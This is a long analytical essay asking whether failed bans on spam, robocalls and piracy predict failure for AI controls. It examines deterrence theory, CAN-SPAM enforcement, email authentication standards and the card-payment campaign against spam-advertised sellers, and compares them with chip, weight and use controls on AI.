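# What decades of failed bans on spam, robocalls and piracy predict for AI controls

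## The argument from failed bans and the concepts needed to test it

Spam (junk e-mail), robocalls (automated phone calls, usually with a recorded or artificial voice) and online piracy (copying music, films or software without a licence) all continue on an enormous scale, decades after lawmakers first acted against them. In the United States, Congress restricted robocalls in 1991 and commercial e-mail in 2003, and copyright law forbade unlicensed copying long before the internet made it easy. Governments now also restrict who may buy artificial intelligence (AI) chips, who may obtain the most capable AI models, and what people may do with those models. Some commentators point to the older bans and expect the new controls to fail too.

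Chris McIsaac of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets and limited government, made this argument in early 2024 in *The government can't stop those AI robocalls, so stay skeptical*, a commentary that The Hill also published. Thousands of people in New Hampshire had just received calls in a faked voice of President Joe Biden, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, had confirmed that its robocall rules cover AI-generated voices. McIsaac expected the FCC's decision to achieve little. Since 1991, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act had prohibited calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice without the recipient's consent, yet by his figures Americans were still getting more than 50 billion unlawful robocalls a year. He briefly mentioned two possible causes, a lack of enforcement authority and outdated definitions,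 but his larger point was that "prohibitions imposed by the government rarely work as intended", and he saw no reason for new bans on AI in elections to do better. His longer study, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Elections* (2024), also ends with alternatives to further government limits.

The 50 billion figure needs a caveat because many robocalls are legal. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* notes that schools use them to announce closures and clinics use them to remind patients of appointments, so any count of all automated calls overstates the number of offences. McIsaac's argument is also inconsistent. He faults policymakers for proposing new bans when they could be making the existing rules work, which assumes that those rules could work, yet he concludes that bans as such do not. If he is right, better drafting would not help with AI. But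 his evidence concerns one statute with two named defects, an agency that lacks powers and an outdated definition. If robocalls persist because of those defects, the lesson for AI is to draft better rules and give the enforcer the powers it needs.

### From the old bans to AI

Written out, the argument runs:

1. The bans on spam, robocalls and piracy failed.
2. Controls on AI resemble those bans.
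3. So controls on AI will fail.

Most readers will accept the first step, at least loosely. The argument depends mainly on the resemblance between the earlier bans and AI controls, which people who make the argument rarely spell out.

This is an argument from analogy, and philosophers have worked out fairly well when such arguments deserve belief. Counting similarities is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example in which "has the same colour as" among swans and "is congruent with" among line segments have the same logical structure, but knowing that swans of one colour flock together doesn't help anyone find congruent line segments. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The features that the two cases share must be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and the cases must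 not be known to differ in anything essential to that connection. According to the encyclopedia, the causal condition is a little too strict, because a strong statistical correlation can also support an analogy. Three old bans are too few to establish such a correlation, so the argument here has to rest on causes.

Spam laws and AI controls both deal with software, but that similarity is only weak evidence that AI controls will fail too. The evidence would be much stronger if spam laws failed because enforcers could not identify the senders, and enforcers also could not identify the users of some AI model. Such a similarity may well hold for some AI controls and not others.

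Writers who apply the historical record to AI in any detail make such distinctions, and their work does not support a forecast about "AI controls" in general. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) is thoroughly sceptical of restricting AI models, arguing that anyone can copy them at almost no cost and that export controls at best cause delay. Yet Stout grants that export controls are most likely to work on physical technology, and wants the firms that sell access to models to police their customers. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that regulators should turn from software to hardware, and cites another failed ban in support, the US attempt in the 1990s to restrict exports of strong encryption. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe how the encryption code spread through academic publications and open-source software, industry objected,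 and the government had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000.

Spam, robocalls and piracy come to mind as precedents because the bans on them failed so visibly, and a sample picked for failure cannot show how often bans fail. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024) looks at commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet instead. Michael Frank, in CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, judges that past technology regulation includes as many failures as successes. Even the spam case is open to dispute, since Rebecca Coyne, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet*, blames political choices more than the technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI, because the two differ, is itself useful.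 By the same reasoning, it would be useful to learn that a ban that failed in the past would work for AI.

### What "failed" can mean

All three bans have failed in the sense that the conduct persists. By that standard, so have the laws against burglary and speeding.

A harder test is whether the law reduced the conduct compared with what would have happened without the law. Volume alone can't show this, because sending a message or placing a call became far cheaper over these decades and there were many more people to reach. Traffic could double under a law that prevented half of what would otherwise have come. McIsaac's 50 billion calls are evidence of persistence, but "rarely work as intended" is a claim about effect. To support it, he would need some estimate of how many calls Americans would get without the 1991 act. Gomes applies a version of this test to controls built into AI chips,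 asking whether they make evasion more costly and complex than it is now. Controls could meet that standard without stopping all evasion.

The last meaning of failure is that the law's benefits were smaller than its enforcement costs and side effects. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, measures social welfare as the gains people get from their acts, minus the harm those acts do, minus the cost of enforcement. A law can reduce the forbidden conduct and still lower welfare, because enforcement is expensive or because the law also deters harmless conduct. Much of Stout's case against banning freely downloadable models is that a ban would fail in this sense, because it would deny rival laboratories little while burdening research and cheap defensive tools. A law that many people ignore can still be worth having if it prevents some harm, is inexpensive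 to enforce and deters little harmless conduct.

A control's leak rate is the share of forbidden items or acts that get past it. How high that rate can be before the control fails depends on what leaks. A spam filter that lets through one junk message in a hundred still makes an inbox usable. But if a control on a copyable file lets out one copy, the recipient can make as many more as they like.

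### When a penalty deters

Shavell's account of deterrence starts from a simple condition. A person who cares only about average outcomes will commit an act if the benefit exceeds the expected sanction, so a penalty deters only when

*p* × *s* > *g*

where *p* is the probability of paying the penalty, *s* is its size and *g* is the gain from the act. Suppose a calling campaign brings in $10,000 and the caller has a one-in-a-hundred chance of ever paying a fine. The fine must then exceed $1 million. Shavell adds that offenders need enough assets to pay, or the sanction will not move them. If the company behind the campaign holds only $50,000, its expected loss is $500, whatever figure the regulator announces. To deter it, the regulator would have to raise the chance of collecting above one in five.

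Cautious offenders fear a large, unlikely sanction more than a smaller, likelier one with the same average loss. In Shavell's example, a person who dislikes risk fears a 20 percent chance of a $1,000 sanction more than a 40 percent chance of a $500 one. Large fines therefore have some deterrent effect on established firms with something to lose, but very little on a shell company.

The probability *p* is the product of several others. The enforcer has to identify the offender, bring them before a court with jurisdiction, show that the statute covers what they did, and collect the money. If each step succeeds half the time, the offender pays in one case out of sixteen. Most of the failure modes (specific reasons a ban does not reduce the conduct it forbids) occur at one of these steps.

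Attribution means establishing which person or firm is behind a message, a call, a copy or a use of an AI model. The evidence must satisfy a court, which sets a higher standard than an engineer would. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, told Congress that it could not effectively enforce a national do-not-e-mail registry and that the list might increase spam. It asked for a system to authenticate senders, so that spammers could no longer conceal where their messages came from. The agency had also considered whether volunteer investigators could trace spammers. Volunteers could link seemingly unrelated messages to a common source, but much of this was educated guesswork that the FTC could not have used as evidence, and they could not issue subpoenas.

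Jurisdiction is the territory and the people and organizations that a court or regulator can reach. A law can apply to people beyond the reach of the courts that enforce it. The robocall statute applies to callers outside the United States if the person who answers is inside it, but an American court cannot collect a judgment from a bank account abroad unless authorities there cooperate.

An outdated definition is one tied to a particular technology, so it stops covering the conduct when the technology changes. McIsaac's complaint about such definitions is fair to one part of the 1991 act but not to another. The act defines an autodialer as equipment that can store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2026). Software that works down a list of customers' numbers doesn't need such a generator. The act's other phrase, "artificial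 or prerecorded voice", describes what the recipient hears, so in 2024 the FCC could apply it to cloned voices without a new statute. Laws that name the harm stay useful even longer. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books", as reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Penalties can also go uncollected. A regulator may win its case and announce a record fine after the offender has spent the money, moved it or dissolved the company. The agency may also lack the power to sue for payment itself. In the deterrence condition, *s* should therefore be the amount the offender expects to pay rather than the fine announced.

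The remaining failure modes have more to do with the offender's business than with the odds of punishment. Spammers, callers and pirates all depend on intermediaries such as phone carriers, banks and internet providers. These firms often earn money on unlawful traffic as well as lawful traffic, and have little reason to refuse it unless a rule holds them responsible. For example, New Hampshire's attorney general traced the fake Biden calls within weeks to a Texas company, Life Corp., and to the carrier that transmitted them, Lingo Telecom, also in Texas. According to Fortune (2024), the FCC had investigated both before for illegal robocalls and had issued a citation to Life Corp. as early as 2003. The firms were neither anonymous nor out of reach, but the earlier enforcement had not driven them out of the business.

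The other problem is that offenders can cheaply replace what they lose. When enforcers disconnect a phone number, seize a web address or shut down a site, the offender gets another. The replacement cost is the money and time this takes. When it is less than a day's takings, a shutdown is a minor business expense. A chokepoint is a resource that is harder to replace because few suppliers provide it and switching is slow or expensive. Pressure on a chokepoint affects *g*. If it pushes the cost of operating above the revenue, the conduct becomes unprofitable even for offenders whom no court will ever identify.

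### What a control on AI acts on

A current AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training to make the model perform well. The weights of the leading downloadable models take up about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), small enough to fit on an ordinary external drive. Training and running a model take compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own computers and customers use the model through accounts, so the provider can watch for abuse and close an account. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Users can then run and alter the model on their own machines and, as Gomes stresses, no longer depend on the provider for anything.

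Controlling weights means letting only a few people or organizations hold the files. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists security against theft, access for a limited set of users and limits on open release, along with more experimental ideas such as models that run only on particular hardware. These measures have to be in place before the files spread. Afterwards, a government could order people to delete their copies, but *The Closing Window* describes verifying deletion as an unsolved problem.

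Controlling compute means licensing chip sales, tracking where chips go, or placing requirements on training runs that exceed a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. These controls mainly affect the development of new models, which *The Closing Window* describes as much easier to restrain than the use of existing ones.

Controls on misuse forbid particular acts, such as fraud or faked voices in phone calls, without restricting the technology itself. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a long-running debate over whether the law should regulate models or their uses, but they prefer to regulate the large developers as firms. *Responsibility follows control* divides responsibility by who makes each choice: developers answer for training and release, product builders for what their products are allowed to do, and users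 for deliberate misuse.

US export controls have targeted chips, then model weights, then hosted models. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the government tightened controls on advanced chips bound for China in October 2022. In January 2025 it extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but a new administration rescinded that rule in May, before its main obligations took effect. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, a leading US developer, that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter went to a single known firm, on American soil, that controlled every copy of the product. The department could not have sent it to the people who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

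## The US law against junk e-mail

Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act (Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing) almost unanimously in 2003, and it took effect on 1 January 2004. Despite its name, the Act lets a company e-mail an advertisement to millions of strangers as long as the message has accurate sender information, an honest subject line, a postal address and a working way to refuse further mail. After a recipient refuses, the company has ten business days to stop. This is an opt-out rule, whereas an opt-in rule would require the recipient's consent before the company sent anything. The Act also created five federal crimes for the tricks spammers use to hide, such as sending mail through a stranger's computer without permission.

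The Act mainly covers messages whose primary purpose is commercial. Political fundraising mail is therefore exempt. *Political Spam* (Slawson, 2024) traces the exemption to the drafters' worry that courts would strike down limits on political speech, and describes political fundraisers as regulating themselves. Phishing messages, which impersonate a bank or a shop to obtain passwords, also fall outside the definition, as the FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) acknowledged. An industry group counted 176 distinct phishing attacks in January 2004 and 14,135 in July 2005. The gap probably mattered little for phishing, because fraud was already illegal and the FTC could sue phishers under its general powers against deceptive practices.

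### The state laws and who may sue

By 2003, 36 states had passed anti-spam laws. According to Rebecca Coyne in Issues in Science and Technology, 22 of these laws required a label such as "ADV" in the subject line, 26 let recipients sue, and California's and Delaware's required consent before the first message. The federal Act overrode any state law written specifically for commercial e-mail, except for rules against falsity or deception. California's consent rule never operated because it was due to start the day the federal Act took effect.

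Coyne regards the override of the state laws as the loss of promising experiments, but Slawson notes that most of those laws had been in force too briefly for anyone to judge them. The FTC later advised Congress against mandatory subject-line labels, which many of the states had chosen as their remedy.

The Act lets the FTC, the Justice Department, several other federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers sue. People who receive spam cannot. According to a legal treatise's chapter on the *CAN-SPAM Act*, courts have stretched the term "Internet access service" to cover any e-mail provider and even most website owners, though a plaintiff still has to show that spam harmed it. Coyne's claim that businesses cannot sue when spam fills their employees' mailboxes is therefore a little too strong. Coyne also complains that Congress gave the FTC the job of suing spammers without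 additional funds or staff.

### Who complied, and who got caught

MX Logic, an e-mail security company, reported that 97 percent of spam broke the Act's rules in 2004. By contrast, when FTC staff tested 100 leading online merchants in 2005, all of them offered a way to opt out and 89 percent honoured it. The Act worked on firms with a reputation to protect, but those firms had never sent most of the spam.

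The FTC nevertheless judged the Act effective. It counted a provision as effective if legitimate marketers followed it or if it made spammers easier to sue. It did not judge the Act by the amount of spam, which it thought depended mostly on filters and spammers' tactics. A law could pass that test without preventing any unlawful messages. In its press release, the FTC also claimed that enforcement had deterred spammers and that consumers were getting less spam than in 2003. In an interview that month with UPI's *The Web* (2005), the lawyer Edward Naughton called the Act "largely ineffective" because the volume of spam had risen. Both could have been right about the trend, since filters could have reduced the spam consumers received even as more was sent.

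The FTC named three hurdles in spam cases: finding the spammer, proving that the spammer was legally responsible, and collecting money. Finding the spammer was the hardest. The FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) describes a large internet provider that gathered more than 45 million spam messages in decoy accounts during 2003. The provider could link only about 2.6 million, or 6 percent, to specific people or firms. It traced those messages to 271 senders and had enough evidence to sue or formally warn 91 of them. Identifying the 91 took about 12,100 hours of work, or 133 hours each, before any litigation. A lawsuit could then cost from under $100,000 to more than $2 million. Prosecutors in Washington State needed four months and 14 formal demands for records to identify one spammer. In telephone fraud cases, the FTC could often identify the culprits with one such demand or none.

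Collecting money from spammers was also hard. The settlement with one spammer, Creaghan Harry, included a $5.9 million judgment but required him to pay only $485,000. The Act lets states and internet providers claim triple damages for some of the worst practices, but the FTC saw little use in this because most such defendants could not have paid even the original sum. Shavell's condition about offenders' assets applied to almost all spammers.

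Spammers also appeared to move abroad, although the FTC found no reliable figure for the share of spam that foreign senders were responsible for. AOL, then one of the largest internet providers, recorded a 10 percent rise in spam from overseas, and another provider found that 56 percent of the spam reaching its customers' inboxes in early 2004 had passed through a server outside the United States. But a server's location is weak evidence of where the spammer lives, because many spammers sent their mail through "zombies", home computers in any country that they had infected and could control remotely. In three cases that the FTC listed as international successes, the defendants were all in the United States but had used foreign website registrars, a company in Cyprus or accounts in Latvia. The agency could not compel a foreign registrar to name its customer, so jurisdiction was a problem even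 when the spammer was in the United States. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 made it easier for the agency to cooperate with foreign counterparts.

### Why there is no do-not-e-mail list

Congress had wanted to know whether a do-not-e-mail registry could repeat the success of the Do Not Call list for telephones. Besides the enforcement problem that the FTC reported in 2004, a registry could have helped spammers identify real addresses, because marketers would have needed to find out which addresses to avoid and spammers could have used the same information.

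In the version of the registry that most bidders proposed, a marketer would submit its mailing list and get back a copy without the registered addresses. A spammer could submit a million guesses, compare the two lists, and conclude that every missing address belonged to someone. Storing each address as a hash, a code that nobody can practically turn back into the original, would not have prevented this, because a spammer could hash the guesses too and see which ones matched. Decoy addresses on the list would have revealed a theft only after it had happened, and the resulting spam would have been as hard to trace as any other. The FTC calculated that 300 million valid addresses would sell for $3 million even at one cent each.

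The agency believed the Do Not Call list had worked because most telemarketers were law-abiding businesses and because phone companies charged for calls, which left a billing trail back to the caller. E-mail senders did not pay per message, so they left no such trail.

### What kept spam out of inboxes

Mail providers did far more than the courts to stop spam. Spam filled their servers and drove away their customers, so they had a strong reason to refuse it, unlike intermediaries that earn money from unlawful traffic. They also remained free to refuse it, because under the U.S. Code the Act does not affect whether a provider may lawfully decline to carry certain types of mail.

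*Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) describes how methods of blocking spam changed. In the 1990s volunteers began to publish blocklists of network addresses known for abuse, which any mail server could consult. From the mid-2000s large providers increasingly relied on machine learning, training their filters on mail from huge numbers of customers.

By 2005 a typical e-mail provider filtered spam in two stages. It first refused connections from addresses with a bad record, which in some cases eliminated more than 80 percent of incoming traffic, and then scored the content of what remained. One common scoring method, Bayesian filtering, compares how often a word occurs in known spam and in genuine mail. If a word appears in 20 of every 100 spam messages and one of every 100 genuine ones, and half of all mail is spam, a message containing that word has a 20/21, or about 95 percent,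 chance of being spam. A filter combines many such clues. In the summer of 2005, FTC staff tested two free mail services by posting new addresses on the internet and waiting for spam. One service blocked 86 percent of it and the other 95 percent.

Some providers also stopped spam from leaving their networks. Zombies usually bypassed the provider's own mail server and contacted the recipient's server directly, through a channel called port 25. These providers closed that channel to ordinary customers and capped how many messages each customer could send. One reported that spam from zombies on its network fell almost to zero. But there were thousands of providers worldwide, and spammers could switch to zombies on networks that had not taken these steps.

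Filters work better when they can verify where a message came from, which the original e-mail protocol does not let them do. A message has two sender addresses, one on the electronic "envelope" that mail servers exchange and one on the "From" line that the reader sees. A sender could put anything in either. Engineers developed three standards to fix this. Together they work as follows for a message that appears to come from a bank at the domain bank.example.

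The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the domain on the envelope. The bank uses the domain name system, the internet's public directory, to publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the list for the envelope's domain and checks whether the sending server is on it. A spammer can get around this by putting their own domain on the envelope and bank.example on the "From" line. Legitimate mail can also fail the check when another server forwards it.

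DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a digital signature to a message. The bank's server signs the message with a secret key, and the receiving server verifies the signature with a public key the bank published in the same directory. A valid signature shows that someone with the domain's key signed the message and that nobody has since altered the signed parts. The signature usually remains valid when the message is forwarded. But the signing domain can differ from the one the reader sees.

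DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to the "From" line. The receiving server checks whether the visible domain matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. If it doesn't, the server looks up the bank's published policy, which may be to deliver the message anyway, treat it as suspicious, or reject it. The bank can also receive reports that help it discover mistakes in its own systems and forgeries.

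A spammer can still register a new domain and pass all three checks. Once filters flag that domain, the spammer has to buy another and build up its reputation, so authentication makes domains harder to replace. Filters can act on the domain alone, but a court needs to know who is responsible for the mail, and authentication doesn't identify that person.

Using SPF, DKIM and DMARC was voluntary for years, but Google and Yahoo have required it of bulk senders since February 2024. Microsoft introduced similar requirements for its consumer mail service in 2025. Google's rule applies to anyone who sends more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. Google and Yahoo also require marketing mail to include a one-click way to unsubscribe, and they expect senders to honor requests within two days, a much shorter deadline than the Act's. Marketers run only a small risk of being sued for ignoring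 the Act, but they may lose access to every Gmail user if they ignore Google's rules.

This private enforcement has drawbacks. Gamba and colleagues find that small senders often cannot get their mail delivered and cannot learn why. An industry forum with restricted membership and unpublished proceedings sets many of the standards. When volunteers ran the blocklists, people argued in public over who belonged on a list and how to get off it. The public's say in filtering shrank sharply as inboxes improved, though Gamba and colleagues leave open whether the improvement required that loss.

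### Spam sent and spam seen

About 160 billion spam messages go out every day, nearly half of all e-mail, by the estimate Coyne uses. Such totals are rough, and Slawson cites one estimate of 320 billion for a whole year and another of 283 billion for July 2021 alone. Spam's share of e-mail is a somewhat steadier measure, and it has not changed much in two decades. It was just over half in 2003, and forecasts for 2007 ranged from 60 to 90 percent.

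Much less spam reaches people's inboxes. Google has said that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malicious software, though that figure depends on what Google counts as spam. Gamba and colleagues also conclude that inbox spam at the big providers is far below its mid-2000s level.

Better filtering can increase the amount of spam sent. If a filter stops 95 percent of a spammer's messages, the spammer must send 20 times as many to reach the same number of people, and may well do so when each message costs almost nothing. The volume of spam sent is therefore a poor measure of the harm it does.

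Some of the junk e-mail that still reaches inboxes is legal. In the Issues in Science and Technology podcast interview *You Have 9,870 Unread Messages*, Coyne describes a neglected personal account filled with advertisements for a weight-loss drug and car insurance, appeals from politicians, and false warnings about hacked accounts. The warnings are fraud, but the Act does not cover the political appeals, and the advertisements are legal if they follow its rules.

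### A weak law or untraceable senders?

Coyne blames the political choices Congress made in 2003, when it chose an opt-out rule, shut out private plaintiffs, provided no money and overrode stricter state laws. She thinks these choices reflected a belief, convenient for the marketing industry, that nobody could govern the internet anyway. Others put more weight on forged senders, hijacked machines and foreign servers. Coyne accepts that these were real obstacles and does not claim that the states would have found a complete solution.

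Her explanation implies that a stricter law should have done better, and Britain provides a partial test. It introduced an opt-in rule for e-mail to individuals in December 2003. Brightmail, a filtering company, classed 37 percent of incoming British e-mail as spam in June 2003, 54.9 percent in December and 60.1 percent in April 2004. The FTC concluded that the rule had made no meaningful difference, but growth in spam's share slowed from about three percentage points a month before the rule to a little over one point a month afterwards. Four months of one company's data are not enough to establish that the rule caused the slowdown, and spam's share still rose under a law much stricter than the American one.

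In a 2004 survey that the FTC cites, Canadians said they were getting less spam than a year earlier, although Canada's opt-in law did not take effect until 2014. People's impressions are imperfect evidence, but an improvement without such a law fits the view that filters were the main reason people received less spam.

More plaintiffs would not have helped much against the worst offenders either. The large internet providers could already sue, and they had good lawyers and the technical records, but some still concluded that lawsuits were expensive and often failed to stop spam. They put most of their anti-spam budgets into filters. Individual recipients would have had the same trouble identifying spammers, with fewer resources. Extra money for the FTC might have paid for more of those investigations, but not for very many at 133 hours each.

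Coyne's explanation fits senders who can be found much better. Most of the retailers that obeyed the opt-out rule would presumably have obeyed an opt-in rule too. An opt-in rule would have made much of the advertising in her neglected account illegal, and its senders would be easy to identify. The law permits this kind of spam because Congress wanted it to.

She also has a point about criminal spam, though the remedies she emphasises would not have affected it. Spammers could forge sender addresses because of how engineers had designed e-mail, and that design could change. In 2004 the FTC set out a plan under which it might impose an authentication standard if the industry failed to agree on one. It never imposed one, and the largest providers made authentication compulsory for bulk mail only two decades later. An earlier mandate would not have stopped spammers from buying domains, but it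 would have made forgery harder while the problem was at its worst. Cutting off payments for what spam advertised, another measure that did not depend on finding the sender, also came from outside the Act.

### The parallel with state AI laws

Coyne's article is also a warning about AI. States have passed or proposed many different AI laws, on subjects like discrimination in hiring and health care, and companies want Congress to replace them with a single national rule. OpenAI told the White House that a "patchwork of regulations" could slow innovation and weaken America's lead. The US Chamber of Commerce predicted heavy compliance costs, especially for small businesses. Supporters of CAN-SPAM had argued much the same. Senator Ron Wyden, one of its main sponsors, said that e-mail does not recognise state borders.

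The argument for uniform rules was strong for e-mail, because an address does not reveal which state its owner lives in. It applies almost as well to state rules on how developers build a model they will offer nationwide. It is weaker for rules on how a model is used, since an employer or a hospital knows which state it operates in. Coyne accepts that uniform rules can reduce costs and confusion, but observes that technology companies tend to start calling for them when state laws begin to hurt their business.

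Congress has so far been less willing to override the states than it was in 2003. Senator Ted Cruz's proposal for a ten-year ban on state AI laws failed in 2025. President Trump then issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It created a task force to challenge state laws and made some federal broadband grants depend on whether a state keeps AI laws the administration considers too onerous. But an executive order cannot override a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and when Coyne published her article in spring 2026, the administration was still relying on lawsuits and grant conditions.

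The history of spam supports a narrower warning than hers. Nobody had shown that the state spam laws worked, so we can't say that overriding them made spam worse. But the override ended experiments that might have shown whether a consent rule or a right to sue would make a difference. Overriding state AI laws would also end the chance to learn whether they work. A plain ban on state AI laws, like the one Cruz proposed, would put nothing in their place, whereas CAN-SPAM at least gave legitimate marketers rules that most of them followed.

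## Cutting off payment for goods advertised by spam

Most spam advertised something for sale, so somebody had to collect the buyer's money, even when the spammer hid behind a forged address and a stranger's computer. *PharmaLeaks*, a study by McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues of the leaked records of three online drug businesses, cites a 2010 estimate by the security company Symantec that 80 percent of spam advertised medicines without a prescription. From 2011, brand owners and card networks cut many such sellers off from card payments, which they could do without using CAN-SPAM, going to court or identifying any spammers.

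### From the message to the parcel

By then most spammers advertised for affiliate programmes rather than selling anything themselves. These businesses ran the online shops, took the payments, arranged delivery and paid the spammer a commission, typically 30 to 50 percent of each sale. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) followed one such sale from beginning to end.

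On 27 October 2010 a network of infected computers called Grum sent out an e-mail that promised the official Viagra site and showed a picture of pills with prices. The picture linked to a domain registered nine days earlier through a Russian registrar. A server in China translated the domain name into the address of a machine in Brazil, which hosted a shop called Pharmacy Express. The shop belonged to a Russian affiliate programme named Mailien. At checkout it sent the buyer to a payment site in Turkey, and the buyer's bank sent the money to Azerigazbank in Baku, Azerbaijan. Ten days later the order arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

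A Visa or Mastercard payment involves two banks: the one that issued the buyer's card, and the acquiring bank, which holds the seller's merchant account and accepts the money. The card network connects the two, and its contracts allow it to fine or expel an acquiring bank that handles forbidden sales.

### Three banks behind 95 percent of the spam

Levchenko and colleagues wanted to know which link in this chain had the fewest substitutes. Between August and October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam, some supplied by anti-spam companies and some captured from infected computers that they ran and monitored. Their software visited the domains in 98 percent of these addresses and identified shops selling medicines and herbal remedies, replica luxury goods or counterfeit software. About 38 percent of the addresses led to such shops. The shops used some 69,000 domains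 but belonged to only 45 affiliate programmes and store brands.

A web page doesn't show which bank will take the money, so the researchers attempted 120 purchases, using a new prepaid Visa card each time. In 76 cases, the card issuer's records showed them the seller's bank. Of the 56 payments that went through completely, 49 resulted in a delivery. The sellers were working businesses that wanted repeat customers and few refund claims.

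Levchenko and colleagues found that three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payment for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in their study. They weighted each programme by how much spam advertised it, so the figure is not a share of sales. They also assumed that all of a programme's shops used the same bank, and their repeat purchases supported this, with two exceptions.

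Other links in the chain were concentrated too. A single Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40 percent of the spam-advertised domains. But there were roughly 900 accredited registrars, and a shop that lost its domain could buy another for under a dollar. Opening a merchant account, by contrast, took at least five days even through a middleman, and few banks would knowingly accept this kind of business. The researchers kept making purchases for four more months. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but only one bank was new to the study.

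The 2011 paper "Click Trajectories" proposed that American card-issuing banks refuse certain payments to acquiring banks on a blacklist. A modest number of test purchases could keep the list up to date faster than sellers could open new accounts. Instead, brand owners went after one merchant account at a time.

### What the complaints did

In mid-2011 Visa tightened its rules. It classed online pharmacies as high-risk and named counterfeit goods among the sales it forbade. A brand owner could buy a counterfeit of its own product and report the sale. The card network then identified the seller's bank, which had to deal with the account or face rising fines.

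In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programmes through this period, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling counterfeit software. Over two years they attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, through 30 banks. They also learned the dates of about 170 complaints, and in all but a handful of cases the account disappeared within 30 days.

The trade in counterfeit software collapsed after one large software company began, in November 2011, to complain about every programme that sold its products, and then about each new account the programmes opened. Most of the programmes had relied on four banks until then. They tried eleven others, and one programme ran its sales through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for counterfeit software. At least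 two programmes survived by dropping the complaining company's products and selling other firms' software, although forum members heard a week later that every programme had closed.

The results for medicines were weaker. The researchers looked at what happened to their next purchase from a programme after one of its merchant accounts fell out of use:

| Next purchase | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint | Medicines, no complaint | Medicines, complaint |
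|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) |
| Went through a different bank | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) |
| Never succeeded | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) |

Complaints forced most drug programmes to change banks, but did not make them more likely to stop taking cards altogether. The share of software sellers that stopped roughly doubled, but that finding rests on six accounts. The evidence for a collapse comes more from the sellers' own announcements than from these counts. Complaints were probably not the only cause, since a Latvian bank that several software programmes used failed that same month in an unrelated banking crisis. Some sellers may have refused orders only because they had spotted the researchers. Neither study measured whether people received less spam as a result.

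Cutting off payment did hurt drug sellers. Krebs on Security (2012), a news site about online crime, quoted a programme manager who said Visa had begun fining merchants $25,000 for every domain that offered Viagra, Cialis or similar brands. He wrote that every sizeable programme had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that some banks had given up the business entirely.

McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked better because it was relentless. A bank that took on one of these sellers could expect a complaint almost at once, so even banks that specialised in risky clients had no reason to accept them. Complaints about medicines were patchier, and the drug trade was larger, more sophisticated and more profitable. Only the brand owner could complain, so drug sellers could also avoid complaints by replacing Viagra with generic sildenafil, which has the same active ingredient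 but not the trademark. Shops that did this lost some sales, because many American buyers didn't know the generic name.

### Working out what makes a chokepoint

A seller could replace a suspended domain within minutes for a few dollars, but losing a bank could mean weeks of work and the loss of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Most of that money was the holdback, the part of a risky merchant's revenue that the bank keeps for months in case customers demand refunds. When a bank closes the account, the seller may never receive this money.

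Whether such losses put an offender out of business depends on how often they happen and how much profit there is to absorb them. Removing a resource makes the business unprofitable when

*n* × *c* > *π*

where *n* is the number of times a month that enforcers remove the resource, *c* is what each removal costs the offender, and *π* is the monthly profit the offender would otherwise have made. The cost *c* includes the price of a replacement, any money forfeited and the profit lost while the business is down. A resource is a chokepoint if enforcers can keep the left side larger than the right at a price they are willing to pay.

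Leaked accounts in *PharmaLeaks* show that RX-Promotion, a Russian drug programme, took in $7.8 million between March and September 2010 and kept 16.3 percent as profit. It spent 1.5 percent of its revenue on domains. If that spending had risen in proportion to takedowns, enforcers would have had to take down its domains about twelve times as fast to wipe out the profit.

If RX-Promotion had lost its merchant accounts, it could have forfeited the money its banks were holding back. Banks commonly held 10 percent of revenue for up to 180 days. With sales of about $1.1 million a month, that comes to roughly $670,000 at any one time, or nearly four months' profit. Repeated closures would take less each time, because a new account has little money in it to forfeit. Over the long run, the seller would lose at most 10 percent of its revenue this way, which would still have left RX-Promotion a profit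 of about 6 percent.

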